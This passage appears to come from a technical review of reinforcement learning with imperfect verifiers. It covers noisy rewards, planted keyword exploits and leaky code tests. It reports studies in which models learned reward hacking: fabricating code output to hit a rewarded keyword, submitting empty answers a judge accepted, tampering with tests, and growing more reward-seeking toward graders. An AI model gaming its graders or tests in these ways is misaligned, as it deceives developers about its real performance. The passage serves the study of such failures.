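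They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 programming problems with random errors added to the rewards. Before training, the model's accuracy on new problems was 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
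| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly complete, possibly because the program gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which would have lowered J further as answers grew longer.

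In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Most answers were wrong at first, so frequent false positives made the rewards more varied. In groups of eight, dividing by that larger spread weakens the initial signal by about a fifth. Over a long enough run, the theory predicts that false negatives do more harm. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time without false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time with them.

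Many developers also penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the push from the rewards balances this penalty. Random errors reduce J, which weakens the push, so they lower the model's final accuracy as well as slowing its training.

### How many flipped rewards a model can tolerate

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward for every answer to a random 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for half the questions.

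These thresholds fit the theory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that reversing all the rewards in a group exactly reverses its advantages. If the rewards are reversed on 40% of questions, the net push in the right direction is 60% − 40% = 20% of the full signal, which equals J when both error rates are 40%.

But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 0% when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. They attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. The theory describes the average effect of many small updates, but if a model is rarely right, a run of bad updates may wipe out its few correct answers before the updates average out.

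Qwen's tolerance may also reflect the model more than the rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning and never checked the answers, the same Qwen model reached 70.2% before declining. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

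The pattern of flips matters as well as the number. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems with known tests. Its best score on new problems was 0.900 with no flips, 0.891 with 10% of whole groups flipped, and 0.864 with 10% of individual answers flipped. Most of these settings had only a few runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Flipping the rewards of individual answers can be worse than flipping those of a whole question. If a model gives eight wrong answers to a question, the group has no effect on training when the verifier rejects them all or mistakenly accepts them all. But if the verifier accepts just one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and training reinforces it. Lv and colleagues expected individual flips to matter less than whole-question flips, but they used a training method that doesn't rescale rewards within each group.

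### When training changes the error rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and an average of 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5, but it accepts one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. At the start of training, 50% of the model's answers are right, 10% are wrong in this way, and 40% are wrong in other ways, which the verifier accepts about 14% of the time.

In the simplest model of selection, each kind of answer spreads at a rate equal to its acceptance rate minus the average reward. The table shows what happens to the three kinds of answer during training.

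| Stage | Right | Favoured wrong kind | Other wrong | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Peak accuracy | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Later | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| Eventually | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.95 | −0.15 |

Accuracy rises at first because training drives out every kind of wrong answer except the one the verifier rewards most. It then falls towards zero because that kind receives a higher reward than right answers do. The average reward rises throughout, so developers who track only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

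The sign of J still shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment. But J depends on which wrong answers the model produces, and training changes those, so we can't predict the outcome of training from J measured beforehand.

### Planting an exploitable error

Egashira and colleagues tested this by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. They started with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time. Each keyword error made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular word.

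| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a keyword that goes with correct working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a keyword that goes with a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

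The models adopted the style of writing that normally goes with the keyword, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. One keyword tended to appear in ordinary worked solutions, so the models kept doing the calculations. Soon the verifier was accepting nearly every answer, so all the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. The other keyword led the models to write code that they could not run and then make up its output. Training reinforced that habit until almost every answer was wrong.

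Egashira and colleagues measured whether a habit helps or hurts by calculating the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to answers that show it. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different short phrase as the planted error. Common phrases that went with worse answers caused collapse. Rarer phrases of that kind usually disappeared during training because correct answers also earned rewards. Phrases that went with better answers tended to spread and cause a plateau.

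The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would harm training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides. Yet the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed them to err consistently in one direction. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate began close to 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

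The effect of an exploit also depends on how reliably it earns reward compared with right answers. When the verifier accepted the harmful keyword only half the time, the models stopped using it and learned almost normally. When it accepted the keyword 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely.

Model judges can fail in the same way even when no one plants an error. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so chance can determine whether a model finds an exploit.

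### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

Programming tests often accept faulty programs because they check only a few inputs. The errors are systematic, since the same faulty program passes every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much these errors matter and registered the main predictions and analyses before collecting the results.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, five times with the original tests, which averaged about three per task, and five times with larger sets, which averaged about 105. Everything else was the same. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, in favour of the larger sets. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

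That margin offers limited reassurance because training improved accuracy on new tasks by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement. The experiment also covered only 400 training steps, and the two models used to replicate it were no larger than the original.

The original tests did reward bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that passed the original tests but failed the larger test sets, and judged 48% of them to be wrong. Many of the others failed because the added tests were faulty. In about one in eight groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the larger set, so all the positive signal went to suspect code.

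Even so, such programs did not become more common during training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the faulty programs varied widely: all 55 in the largest cluster of errors were different. A correct program and a faulty one earned the same reward if both passed, so the rewards did not favor the faulty one.

### Why the results differ

The planted keyword earned a reward on every question, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next one. A faulty program that passes the tests for one task usually earns nothing on another. Training can reinforce it only when that task comes up again, and what the model learns there may not carry over to other tasks. This explains how both experiments could use systematic false positives and get different results.

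Errors that match the model's own mistakes are an intermediate case. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model had no general trick to learn, but the rewards reinforced mistakes it was already inclined to make.

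The claim that models tolerate 40% flipped rewards is compatible with the collapse from a single planted keyword, because the flips don't favour any particular way of answering, while using the keyword always earns a reward. The leaky tests resemble the flips more than the keyword, at least for small models trained briefly.

### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a designer can correct each reward r in the same way as a pass rate, replacing it with

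(r − f)/J.

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In GRPO, this adjustment has no effect if researchers make it before comparing rewards within the group, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. They therefore make it afterwards. Egashira and colleagues note that one such correction is equivalent to changing the learning rate. A small J also makes corrections unstable, since a J of 0.1 multiplies every reward by ten, including the wrong ones.

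Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, also tested a version that needs only the false negative rate. They estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second, small verifier. When they planted errors that made the main verifier reject certain formats, this version raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the improvement was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

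These corrections don't remove an exploitable error. In the example where J was 0.5, the corrected reward averages (0.8 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1 for a right answer and (0.95 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.3 for the favoured kind of wrong answer. That wrong answer still earns more, so training still selects it. When Zhu and Kang tried a correction on the model's own wrong answers, it failed even though they gave it the true error rates.

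### Better verifiers and occasional trusted checks

Replacing the verifier can help more, but higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee better training. Plesner and colleagues used language models as verifiers to predict whether programs would pass their tests. A model trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the two verifiers may have differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

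Developers can also train a judge to reject known exploits. Li, Wu and Liu did this and reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42. None of the runs that had collapsed with the original judge collapsed with the new one. But a new search found other inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A critic trained alongside the model, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), might adapt to new exploits, though it can also learn to mislead the judge.

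Tests for programs are easier to repair. Zhang found that 16 sample programs per task, written before training, were enough to predict which tests would reward faulty code. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false rewards. Such repairs make the reward a better measure of progress, though they added little to the model's ability in Zhang's experiment.

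Developers can use a trusted verifier occasionally if it is too resource-intensive to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues found that using it at one step in ten was enough for learning to be delayed rather than plateau. Once the imperfect verifier accepts everything, its rewards provide no training signal, so even rare trusted steps can determine what the model learns. But preventing collapse required the trusted verifier at every second step, because the steps in between reinforced the wrong method.

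In most cases, the trusted checks did not remove the exploit. The models learned to give right answers that also contained the planted feature, which satisfied both verifiers. Such a model would look accurate in tests but might fall back on the exploit alone if developers resumed training without the trusted verifier.

### How traits spread with reward

Training can reinforce a trait even if the verifier doesn't test for it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers share some trait, and the verifier accepts 60% of those answers and 50% of the others. In the simple selection model used above, the trait's share of answers initially grows at the rate 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.016. This rate is the covariance between having the trait and being accepted, as given by a form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology.

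*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the rule with a small simulated model trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied the link between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the link was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no available action had it.

A model's behavior before reinforcement learning therefore matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the tests. Two of the six began tampering with tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the tampering examples beforehand prevented this.

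One trait that could spread in this way is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to help its user often behave identically. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training models on made-up documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour while users or developers want another. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have followed it on the assumption that users wanted the same thing.

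The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reward-seeking, although the evidence comes from one run and from beliefs the researchers had implanted.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

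To see why, suppose each training step multiplies the odds of a successful strategy, relative to unsuccessful ones, by 1.01. If 1,000 steps all use the same task, the odds of general reward-seeking and of a trick specific to that task both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each trick is reinforced in only ten steps and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.1, while reward-seeking works on every task and is still reinforced in all 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since real strategies overlap and don't succeed every time.

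Reward-seeking can spread even when the verifier is perfect, because it then leads to right answers. But it could make a verifier's previously harmless errors exploitable. Zhang's small models wrote programs that looked like honest attempts, and their mistakes had little in common across tasks. A more capable model might try to guess which inputs the tests would check and write code only for those. That same strategy would earn reward on every task with leaky tests.
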